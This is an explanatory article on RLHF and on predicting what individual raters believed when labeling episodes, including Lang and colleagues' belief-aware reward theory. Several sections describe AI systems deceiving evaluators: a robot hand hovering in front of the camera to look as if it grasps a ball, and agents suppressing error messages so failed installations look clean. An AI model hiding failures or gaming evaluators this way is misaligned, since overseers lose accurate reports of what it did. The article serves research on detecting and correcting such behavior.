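# Predicting with language models what a specific rater believed when labeling an episode

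## Why a label depends on what the rater believed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' behavior. Developers who cannot write down a rule for good behavior show people examples of what the system did, ask which is better, and train the system toward the kind of behavior people chose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for correcting a raw language model, which otherwise tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones.

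Raters, often called "annotators" in the technical literature, can only judge what they think the system did, which can differ from what it actually did. One proposed remedy is to have a language model predict what each rater believed about each example, so that developers can correct for mistaken beliefs before the system learns from them.

### From a choice to a trained system

The modern version comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The system first attempts a task, and one complete run is an episode. Christiano and colleagues cut episodes into clips of one to two seconds, while chatbot developers usually compare whole answers. A rater compares two clips or answers and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a label, and the collected labels are the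 preference data. A program then fits a function to these data, called the learned reward, which gives high scores to the kind of behavior raters picked and low scores to the kind they passed over. Finally, the system adjusts itself to score higher on the learned reward, and its new behavior provides new pairs for raters to compare.

Training uses little human judgment relative to the amount of practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 human choices. The choices took one person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nearly all the practice is scored by the function fitted to these choices, with nobody watching, so the robot also gets a lot of practice at whatever the function wrongly rewards.

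The fitting needs an assumption about how values turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for scoring items from pairwise comparisons, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a learned reward. Write $G(A)$ for the return of episode A, meaning its total value. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

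$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

which is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Two equally good episodes give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%, so under this model raters slip up mainly when the two episodes are close.

Fitting a reward to the recorded labels means searching for the reward that makes them most probable. The program does this by minimizing the sum of $-\log P$ over all the labels. A label adds 0.31 to the sum if the current reward gives the chosen episode a return 1 higher than the other episode's, and 1.31 if it gives a return 1 lower. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the sum, because $P$ depends only on the difference between the two returns.

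Christiano and colleagues expected raters to make some mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other, so they also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Such mistakes are fairly harmless because they fall on either side without any pattern, and enough labels will outweigh them.

### The hand in front of the ball

Other mistakes have a pattern. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball while raters watched through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

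The raters wanted a grasp, thought they saw one, and labeled accordingly, so neither carelessness nor strange values explains the wrong labels. A 10% allowance for random answers doesn't correct this error, because everyone who looks at the same flat picture is liable to misread it in the same way. Collecting more labels doesn't help either and probably makes things worse, since the learned reward then tracks the appearance of grasping more exactly.

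*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar theorem about a system that answers questions whose true answers the evaluator cannot observe. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, then every "robustly capable" agent ends up giving the answer the evaluator would believe instead of the true one. The theorem is about an idealized agent, but the mechanism is the same as in the robot case. When an evaluator's mistakes are predictable, a system can learn to act in ways the evaluator wrongly approves of.

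The white lines worked because the developers had noticed the trick and a simple cue was enough to expose it. Failures in current systems can be harder to expose. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that when a tool fails or a file is missing, language-model agents often return a fluent, complete-looking answer that omits the failure. The failure may appear only as a line such as "download failed" at one step of the run. A rater who reads only the final answer is in the same position as the person behind the camera. Showing raters the whole record would be the counterpart to the white lines, but Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that checking everything an assistant does takes more time as its tasks grow, and that real logs can run to thousands of lines.

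Lang and colleagues separate four things that the standard formula runs together: what happened, what the rater was shown (the observation), what the rater believed, and what the rater values. In the robot hand example, the hand hovered in front of the ball. The rater, who values grasping, saw a flat picture in which hand and ball overlapped and believed that the hand was holding the ball. The formula above includes only what happened and what the rater values, as if raters always saw the whole episode and understood it.

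Suppose, for illustration, that a grasp is worth 2 to the rater, hovering is worth 0, and a clip in which the hand visibly touches the ball without holding it is worth 0.5. A rater who knew the truth would prefer hovering to touching about 38% of the time. Now suppose the rater sees the flat picture and is 90% sure that the hovering clip shows a grasp. The rater then expects a return of 1.8 from that clip, 1.3 more than from the touching clip, and prefers it about 79% of the time. A program that fits the standard formula to many such labels will estimate that hovering is worth 1.3 more than touching, when by the rater's own values it is worth 0.5 less. Further training will then produce a lot of hovering.

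If the program had been given the 90% figure, it could have interpreted the same labels correctly, as evidence about the value of a probable grasp. The labels alone do not contain that information, because a rater who saw clearly that the hand was only hovering, and liked that, could have made the same choices. Any surprising label has at least two possible explanations, an unusual belief or an unusual value, and developers who want to correct for unusual beliefs need independent evidence of what the rater believed.

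Dropping the learned reward does not avoid this problem. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) skip the fitted reward function and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that their analysis also covers these methods, because the input comparisons are the same.

Labels also depend on more than a rater's values and beliefs. The RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that the single reward number also reflects the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no stable preference, since people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In that paper, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful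 for 18.6% of prompts. Knowing exactly what every rater believed would not fix labels that express no stable preference.

### What happened, and what the system can do

The robot-hand raters wrongly believed that a grasp had taken place. Raters also hold beliefs about how capable the system is, and these can change a label even when the rater has seen everything that happened.

A rater's belief matters most when a clip stops before the outcome is clear. For example, a video might end as a car heads fast toward a narrow gap in traffic. Getting through would be worth 2 and a crash −6, and the rater compares this clip with one of a slow, uneventful drive worth 1. A rater who gives the car a 95% chance of getting through expects 1.6 from the fast clip and prefers it about 65% of the time. Another rater with identical values gives it a 70% chance, expects −0.4, and prefers the fast clip only about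 20% of the time. The two raters agree about every event in the frames they saw, and their preferences differ only because they disagree about how likely the driver is to get through.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes people as judging an unfinished attempt by imagining how it will likely end, so their preference can reverse when they expect a bad ending instead of a good one. A score that counts only the reward collected so far does not account for the expected ending.

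*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preference model in which a rater's choice depends on what the rater thinks the particular system can do. In most earlier models, the choice reflected either the rater's reward function or a judgment of how well things would go if the system acted optimally from then on. The paper supports its model with a human study, a gridworld experiment and a bound on the damage from wrong beliefs.

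Mistakes in the two kinds of belief need different corrections. More camera angles or a fuller log can correct a mistake about what happened. A rater who is wrong about what the car would have done next would need to see other drives by the same system, because extra footage from the same clip can't show that. The system also changes during training, so an impression of its skill that was accurate in the first batch of comparisons may be out of date by the tenth.

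### An experiment with primed raters

Dandekar and colleagues directly tested whether raters' beliefs about a system's capability affect their labels. Before comparing pairs of simulated driving videos, one group of participants watched the system drive safely, a second watched it drive unsafely, and a third watched nothing. The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the checks, and analyzed 46 per group. They averaged each person's answers into a single score, using only those given with very high confidence.

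The safe and unsafe groups differed (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Cliff's delta is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.31 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect is noticeable, but the groups' scores overlap heavily. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

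That last result does not prove that the priming videos had no effect. If the unprimed group fell about midway between the two primed groups, its gap from each would be half the gap between them, and a study with 46 people per group would detect a gap of that size only about one time in four. Still, the unprimed participants most resemble ordinary raters, who see no special video before they start. The experiment supports the claim that opposite impressions of a system can lead people to label it differently, but it gives much less reason to think that the impressions raters normally bring distort their labels by any particular amount.

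Averaging each person's answers into one score makes statistical sense, because those answers are not independent evidence and counting them separately would overstate the sample size. But the score hides where the effect came from. Every comparison may have shifted a little, or two or three ambiguous clips may have shifted a lot while the rest stayed the same. Anyone who hopes to correct individual labels would want to know which happened, and a group difference in averages doesn't show this. It also doesn't show what any one participant believed about any one video.

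The confidence filter worries me-

thodologists would raise for a general reason: it selects on something measured after the treatment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018), were writing about political science, where 35 of the 75 experimental articles they examined did something similar. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start. Dropping data according to a later measurement can undo that, and the resulting bias can have any size and point in either direction.

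In the driving study, suppose that cautious people always prefer the slow clip and bold people always prefer the fast one, whatever they watched beforehand, and that the unsafe video makes cautious people very sure of their choice while the safe video leaves them hesitant. The filter would then keep the cautious people's answers in the unsafe group and discard them in the safe group. The two groups' average answers would differ even though the videos changed nobody's choice. Nothing suggests this happened, but the filtered comparison cannot rule it out. Analyzing all the answers would avoid the problem. The checks that removed 113 of the 259 recruits could cause the same problem if any of those checks came after the priming videos.

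The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about capability can influence labels, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly. Together with the robot hand example, it gives developers a reason to find out what their raters believe.

### The proposal

Asking every rater what they believed about every episode would be slow, so researchers have looked for a way to predict those beliefs. Lang and colleagues noted that beliefs can differ between people and suggested learning a model of them. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using the internal representations of adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to mimic what human evaluators believe.

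A simpler version needs only a language model and a prompt. The prompt contains what the rater saw, and perhaps some information about the rater, and the model outputs probabilities for what the rater believed had happened or would happen next. Developers then use those probabilities to correct the preference data, either by fitting the reward to the episode the rater believed happened instead of the real one, or by giving less weight to labels that are probably based on a mistake.

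The model has to predict what the rater believed, because it could correctly predict that a rater will choose the hovering hand without predicting whether the rater was fooled. The prediction also has to be about the particular rater, because a prediction for the average person will be wrong about the one who noticed the gap between the hand and the ball. The proposal to be tested is that a language model can predict what this rater believed about this episode accurately enough that correcting the label with its prediction brings the learned reward closer to what the rater values.

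## Stating exactly what has to be predicted

The phrase "what the rater believed" is too vague to score predictions against. A rater who reads an installation log may be certain that the installation worked, think it likely, or suspect a problem but give the system the benefit of the doubt. Lang and colleagues replace the phrase with a probability distribution. One can then work out how a belief turns into a label and how much developers would gain from predicting beliefs perfectly.

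### From an observation to a label

Write $s$ for everything that happened in an episode and $o$ for the part that the rater saw. The rater's belief $B(s \mid o)$ assigns a probability to each episode that might lie behind the observation. The rater values the observation at its expected return under that belief,

$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and chooses between two observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these expected returns in place of actual ones. (The original also has a factor for how reliably the rater picks the better-looking option, which equals 1 here.)

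The belief $B$ can be any distribution, so the model covers even gullible or paranoid raters. A perfectly rational rater would compute $B$ with Bayes' rule and would need a prior over how the system tends to behave, because a clean log from a competent installer is better evidence of success than the same log from a clumsy one. Beliefs about capability, which Dandekar and colleagues studied, can therefore also affect what a rater thinks happened in a finished episode.

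Ordinary fitting leaves $B$ out. Lang and colleagues prove that the program then gives each episode the return $\bar{G}(o)$, the value of what the rater thought had happened, if comparisons are unlimited and the same episode always produces the same observation. Training on that return favors whatever looks best to the rater.

Real raters don't know exactly how the system behaves. If they did, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, their overestimates of some episodes would cancel their underestimates of others, and the system's average apparent return would equal its average actual return.

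### Hidden errors, and the cost of suspicion

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips, while the rater reads a log of what the commands printed. The agent can add a few characters to a command to discard its error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A log that mentions only the drivers may come from an agent that never tried to install CUDA, or from one that tried and failed with the error messages hidden.

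In the experiments, the return is 1 for stopping after the drivers, 11 for a working CUDA installation, and −4 for a failure that shows in the log. A hidden failure has a return of −5, which is lower because the rater dislikes concealment.

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees a drivers-only log thinks an early stop and a hidden failure equally likely. The rater then expects a return of −2 from that log, so a hidden failure looks 2 better than an open one, though its true return is 1 lower. Over many runs, an agent that hides its errors averages 3 but appears to average 4.5, while an agent with normal logging averages 3.5 and appears to do so. Training on the fitted return therefore produces the agent that hides its errors.

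Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They compare a policy (a way of behaving) with a reference policy, here the one that is actually best. A policy shows deceptive inflation, regardless of intent, if, compared with the reference policy, the rater overestimates its episodes by more on average and its apparent return is higher. The rater never overestimates the agent with normal logging, but overestimates the hiding agent by 3 in half of its runs, or 1.5 on average.

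A more suspicious rater would remove the agent's incentive to hide failures. Once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, they judge the drivers-only log to be worse than an open failure. In simulations, the agent's behavior switched exactly at the calculated threshold.

However, a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater is 90% sure that a drivers-only log hides a failure. The rater then values stopping at −4.4, when it is really worth 1. Trying CUDA with normal logging averages −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because the whole attempt is visible. Since −2.5 is higher than −4.4, the trained agent attempts an installation that will nearly always fail, only to avoid suspicion.

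A policy shows overjustification when the rater underestimates its return by less than the reference policy's, but its actual return is lower. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

If ordinary fitting selects a policy that looks best but isn't, and the best policy doesn't look best, then at least one of these two failures must occur. A policy's apparent return minus its actual return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The selected policy has a higher apparent return and a lower actual return than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower.

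### What labels reveal once the beliefs are known

Now suppose that developers know $B$ exactly, for every observation, and have as many labels as they like. The labels give them $\bar{G}(o)$ for each observation, up to a constant. They want $G$, the return of each episode. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ is consistent with all the labels exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

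The constant $c$ is harmless because it changes no ranking. The ambiguity comes from $G'$, which can be anything in the overlap of two spaces.

The kernel of $B$, $\ker B$, contains the changes to returns that cancel out in the rater's expectations. If a rater finds two episodes equally likely after seeing some log, raising one episode's return by 10 and lowering the other's by 10 leaves the log's expected return unchanged. The labels stay the same, so they can't be used to distinguish the original returns from the changed ones.

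The space $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, the image of $\Gamma$, contains the return functions that one can build by giving each state (each situation the agent passes through) a fixed reward and adding up the rewards over the episode. Developers who accept this restriction on what values could look like can rule out any candidate outside $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, even if the labels would allow it.

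In the CUDA task the two spaces do overlap. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the labels determine only an average of the returns in those two cases. If a rater finds the two cases equally likely, the true returns of 11 and 11 fit the labels no better than a function that gives 21 to a success with error messages switched off and 1 to a success with normal logging. An agent trained on that function would switch off error messages, even if the developers had made no mistake about the rater's beliefs.

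In the paper's companion task, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and the ambiguity disappears. With normal logging, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so the rater can't tell it from an agent that skipped NumPy. But other episodes determine the value of skipping it. Comparing an agent that does nothing with one that visibly fails straight away gives the penalty for a failure. Applying that penalty to an episode with a visible failure after Python is installed gives the value of stopping after Python. That value, the rater's belief and the expected return of the quiet log together give the value of a silent success. The argument works only because returns are sums of state rewards, which restricts the return function to $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$.

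Lang and colleagues tried this on four cases, two from each task. For each case, they fitted one reward in the ordinary way and another with the belief model built in, then computed the best policy for each reward.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing the quiet log | Policy after ordinary fitting | Policy after belief-aware fitting | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Yes |
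| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA, normal logging | Stops after drivers (optimal) | Yes |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Stops after Python | Installs, normal logging (optimal) | No |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Installs, verbose logging | Installs, normal logging (optimal) | No |

Ordinary fitting failed in all four cases, and belief-aware fitting found the optimal policy in three. The theory guarantees two of those successes and explains the one failure. The paper attributes the other success, in the second CUDA case, to luck, because the ambiguity there would also have allowed a bad answer.

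The conditions in this experiment were about as easy as possible. The rater was a formula, and the program received both the rater's exact beliefs and its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct episodes. The experiment therefore shows that correct beliefs can make the fit succeed in a toy problem, though sometimes they don't. It did not test predicted beliefs. A separate theorem in the paper covers small errors in $B$, but only for cases without ambiguity. The paper also gives an example in which some return functions that fit the labels perfectly lead to worse behavior than ordinary fitting does.

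### Beliefs about features instead of histories

A belief over whole episodes is too detailed for real tasks. A run of 20 commands, each of which can succeed or fail, has about a million possible histories, and nobody who skims the log has a probability in mind for each one. Lang and colleagues list this among their limitations. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the finding that ordinary fitting can favor behavior that exploits an incomplete view, and objects that hand-specified belief states don't transfer to open-ended agent tasks.

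Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features. A feature is a property of an episode that matters to the rater, such as whether the program works or whether the code has a security hole. Each episode has each feature to some actual degree, and each observation leads the rater to believe in each feature to some degree. The return of an episode is the sum of its features' actual degrees, each multiplied by the value the rater puts on that feature. The return the rater perceives is the same sum with believed degrees in place of actual ones.

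This description also covers mistakes not caused by missing footage. For example, a rater can see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

Features also make the inference much easier. In one of the paper's examples, a child named Alice rates four stories. She gives −3 to a story that breaks rules and has a moral, 1 to one that is told out of order and has a moral, and 0 to one that is scary and has a moral. The fourth story is told very much out of order (degree 3) and has a heavy moral (degree 2), and she gives it 4. These ratings give four equations in four unknowns, with one solution: rule-breaking is worth −2 to Alice, out-of-order telling 2, scariness 1, and a moral −1. Anyone who can identify a new story's features can now work out how much Alice would like it.

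This version has the same ambiguity, but it is easier to interpret. Suppose raters judge blocks of code, and one block contains a security hole that the rater misses. If the rater never believes that any block has a hole, the labels contain no information about the value of holes, and a reward function that rewards security holes fits them perfectly. Lang and Forré then add another block with a hole that the rater does notice. This determines the value of holes, so the inference is correct even though the rater still misses the hole in the first block. Raters therefore don't have to catch every problem, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem and the developers know when they did.

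Lang and Forré mostly assume that the rater can report a number, as Alice did. If the rater chooses between pairs instead, those numbers are known only up to a constant, and the guarantee then holds only if the feature strengths add up to the same total everywhere. The internal representations of language models generally don't meet that condition. Lang and Forré also assume that values add across features. If a security hole matters only in a program that works, the rater's separate beliefs about "works" and "has a hole" aren't enough, and the combination has to be its own feature.

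Nobody has a list of any rater's true features, so Lang and Forré define when another belief model can stand in for the rater's. One belief model covers another if, for every set of values possible in the covered model, the stand-in has a set of values that gives every episode the same return and every observation the same perceived return. The stand-in's features may still be quite different from the rater's. If a stand-in covers the rater's true belief model and has no ambiguity of its own, any values that make it match the rater's feedback also give the correct return.

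Covering the rater's model isn't sufficient, because a more flexible stand-in can add ambiguity that the true model lacks. In the paper's example, a rater sees a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, only from below. The rater cares where the hand is relative to the button, but not whether the scene is mirrored. A stand-in that treats mirror-image scenes as separate covers the rater's model, but it can assign +1 to a button press in one scene and −1 to a press in its mirror image, even though the two look the same from below. Requiring mirror-image scenes to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity, and the stand-in still covers the rater's model.

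The idea is attractive, but nobody can check covering directly, because its definition refers to the rater's true belief model. Lang and Forré propose building the stand-in from language models, and they call this proposal preliminary.

Features greatly reduce what has to be predicted about a rater's beliefs. The predictor only has to estimate, for a particular rater and observation, how strongly the rater believed in each feature that affects value, rather than reconstruct everything the rater imagined about the run. When the observation is a clean installation log, that may be a single number.

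### One label, many explanations

The smallest version of the installation task has just one belief and one value. A working installation is worth $+v$ to the rater, a hidden failure $-v$, and a reference episode 0. The rater sees a clean log and believes with probability $b$ that the installation worked. The expected return of the log is $bv - (1-b)v$, and because the reference is worth 0, this is also the log-odds of preferring the clean log (the logarithm of the chance of preferring it divided by the chance of not preferring it):

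$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = (2b - 1)\,v.$$

With $b = 0.9$ and $v = 1$ the log-odds are 0.8, and the rater prefers the clean log about 69% of the time. Ordinary fitting gives a return of +0.8 to every episode with a clean log, including the hidden failures, whose true return is −1. Given $b$, a program can divide the fitted return by $2b - 1 = 0.8$ and recover $v = 1$.

The 0.9 is the rater's own confidence. When a language model outputs "90%", it could mean that the rater was 90% sure it worked, or that the rater was certain one way or the other and there is a 90% chance the rater was certain it worked. The difference is small at $v = 1$, where the rater prefers the clean log 69% of the time under the first reading and 68% under the second. At $v = 3$, the figures are 92% and 86%. A prompt therefore has to specify which of the two probabilities the model should output.

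The labels can't determine $v$ unless $b$ is known. Log-odds of 0.8 also fit a rater with $b = 0.7$ and $v = 2$, one with $b = 0.6$ and $v = 4$, or one with $b = 0.1$ and $v = -1$, who is nearly sure that the installation failed and is pleased about it. More labels on the same comparison will make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but won't show which of these raters gave them. A language model could therefore give the correct probability of 69% every time and still be wrong about $b$.

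A different comparison, in which the rater watches the installed program run, can help. If we assume that the rater believes what they see, the log-odds against the reference are $v$, and the clean-log labels then give $b$. But estimating log-odds takes many labels, since each label records only one choice. The result is a typical $b$ for logs of that kind, whereas developers want to know what the rater concluded from one particular log.

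Knowing $b$ is not always enough to recover the rater's values. At $b = 0.5$ the log-odds are 0 whatever $v$ is, so the labels contain no information about those values. The example also assumes that success and hidden failure are worth equal and opposite amounts. Without that assumption, at $b = 0.9$, a working installation worth 0.5 and a hidden failure worth 3.5 also give exactly 0.8. The assumption has the same role in the example as $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ has in the theorem.

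*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result about inferring people's values from their behavior, and the rater who expects failure and likes it is a small instance of it. The paper splits a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns values into actions, with all its biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behavior, $p(R)$. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. In particular, let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. The pair $(-p, -R)$ then produces exactly the same behavior as $(p, R)$, so an observer can't distinguish a person who competently pursues some goals from one who wants the reverse and gets everything backwards. Replacing $b$ with $1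 - b$ and $v$ with $-v$ applies the same reversal to the rater.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out people like the second one, however absurd they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and on that measure the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs are even worse, such as a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the reward is, combined with a reward of zero for everything. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help in general either. An assumption about how people think or what they want does help, if it goes beyond the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they point out that people must share some, because people so often agree about one another's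 motives and mistakes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lang and colleagues, who get a positive result because they take the planner as given, including the rater's beliefs. Belief prediction tries to supply those beliefs from outside the preference data, since a program that learned beliefs and values together from the labels alone could infer the reversed rater.

The obvious way to get outside information is to ask raters what they thought had happened. Their answers are only more behavior, so this requires assuming that "I thought it worked" reports a belief. People routinely make that assumption about each other, and it is far weaker than guessing $b$, but relying on it makes every later step depend on how well the raters are questioned.

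## Measuring what raters really believed, and scoring the predictions

A language model's prediction that a rater was 90% sure of something can only be compared with what the rater said or did, because the belief itself can't be observed directly. Testing these predictions therefore starts with questioning raters, and the questions can affect their answers.

### Asking for a probability

The most direct way to measure a rater's belief is to ask, right after they label the episode, how likely they think it is that a specific claim is true, such as "CUDA works at the end of this run". This takes a few seconds, and the answer is an estimate of $b$ in the installation example.

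Raters should give their label first and their confidence afterward. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), people saw two squares of dots flash on a screen, one with 45 dots and one with 55, and chose which had more. When they picked left or right, they were correct 79.2% of the time. When they had to choose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", accuracy fell to 71.3%. When the confidence question came after the choice, accuracy was 79.8%, about the same as with no confidence question.

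Even a question asked after a decision can affect how people decide, because they learn to expect it. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, cite an earlier experiment in which confidence ratings given after each decision slowed the decisions by 23–24%. They traced the effect of such ratings on performance to the word "confident", and the effect disappeared when they rephrased the question. A more obvious danger with AI episodes is that a rater who has answered three questions about hidden errors will look for hidden errors in the fourth log. Developers can limit this by asking about a random fraction of episodes and including questions about harmless facts. They can measure the remaining influence by comparing the labels with those of raters who never get such questions.

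The answer format also affects the percentages people report. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) asked people how likely they were to rank first in a randomly composed group of four. Those who divided 100% between ranking first and not ranking first put 38% on first, on average. Those who divided it among all four ranks put 22% there. Zihlmann models each answer as a weighted average of the person's real belief and an even split over the available answers, which puts 50% on first in one format and 25% in the other. This 25-point difference changed the average answer by 16 points, so under this model the even split has a weight of 0.64, and both averages imply a real belief of about 17%.

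A distortion that strong would ruin the correction in the installation example. A rater who is really 90% sure would report 64.4% on a yes-or-no question. A program that used that figure would divide the fitted return of 0.8 by 0.288 and estimate the value of a working installation at about 2.8, instead of the true value of 1. In Zihlmann's three other settings, which included sports betting, the two formats differed by 8 points or less, so the size of the distortion depends on the question. Developers could measure it by giving each format to a random half of their raters. They could then correct the average answer, but correcting one rater's answer this way assumes that the format affects everyone equally.

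Evidence is mixed on whether paying people for accuracy makes their answers more careful. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) gave 470 online workers either a flat fee or pay under one of two rules that reward honest probabilities. On events with known odds, such as die rolls, average accuracy was the same in all three groups. On questions of fact, the flat-fee group more often gave exactly 50% as their answer, possibly because they didn't think about the question. Careless answers of 50% are especially harmful here because they would lead developers to discard good labels as uninformative.

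One of those rules, the binarized scoring rule, rewards accurate reports with a higher chance of winning a prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version in which participants reported a probability $q$ that a hidden urn was red. They won $8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if it was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. Someone who knows the true chance is 80% and reports 80% wins 84% of the time. Reporting 70% instead lowers that by only one point and raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, which many people found tempting. Participants who saw these numbers moved their reports toward 50%, while those who didn't see them showed no systematic bias. Developers who pay raters to report their beliefs should probably leave the payoff table out of the instructions.

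Paying raters for accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. It gives raters a reason to study a log more carefully than they would for an ordinary label, so the developers would be measuring the beliefs of unusually careful raters.

### Asking for reasons

A written reason can reveal a belief that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a rater might write "it retried the download and the second attempt worked" when the log shows no second attempt. The usual objection is that people make up their reasons afterward. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes a study in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

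In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected. People often fail to notice and then explain why they picked the rejected option, as Taya, Gupta and colleagues describe in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014). *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) disputes part of this, with evidence from pupil measurements and behavior that many participants do detect the swap, though they may not report it. This is still a problem for developers, because a rater who notices something odd in a log may not mention it either.

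These findings are mostly about why people chose something, whereas belief prediction is about what they thought had happened. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (2021) points out that Nisbett and Wilson drew this distinction themselves, and thought that people know what they are attending to and feeling. People also answer "why" questions more accurately than the stockings study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants reported how much weight they had given to each attribute of the options. The correlation between their reports and the weights that best fitted their actual choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies.

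So a good prompt is "What do you think the system did after the download?" rather than "Why did you prefer A?" Raters can still describe the run in a way that fits the choice they just made, whether they answer in writing or with a percentage. Having some raters answer before they label would show how large this effect is, though answering first might influence the label.

### Planted episodes and second looks

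Developers can also plant episodes whose hidden facts they know. They can then check whether a rater's stated belief was true and find the logs that people misread, though a planted episode doesn't reveal what the rater really believed.

The most useful planted episodes come in pairs with identical logs, where an installation worked in one episode and failed silently in the other. The rater can't tell the two apart, so whether the installation worked can't affect what they believe. If a language model with access to the full record predicts different beliefs for the two episodes, it is using information the rater never had.

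However, plants can make raters suspicious. Suppose 2% of ordinary clean logs contain a hidden failure, but half of the planted ones do. Raters who find out how the plants ended will start to distrust clean logs in general, and their labels will change along with their beliefs. It is safer to keep plants rare and reveal the outcomes only when the job is over.

As a further check, researchers can show raters the full episode and ask for the label again. This measures whether the mistaken belief affected the label, which a stated probability cannot do. If a rater was fooled about the installation but would have preferred that episode anyway, the label needs no correction.

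Raters may change a label for reasons other than the new information. Some would answer differently if they saw the same thing twice, and some will take the second look as a hint that they got it wrong. Half of the raters should therefore see only the original observation again. If 30% of labels change after raters see the full episode and 12% change after a plain repeat (both numbers are invented), the new information accounts for about 18 percentage points.

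Raters should state their beliefs before the second look, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. A rater who has just seen the hidden error message can't reliably report whether they had suspected one.

### Mistakes and real differences of view in VariErr

The best existing template for such a second look is *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a language-processing study designed to separate mistaken labels from labels that reflected a defensible reading. The task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a text makes a statement true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The study used 500 items on which people were already known to disagree.

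In the first round, four annotators labeled every item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give more than one label, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

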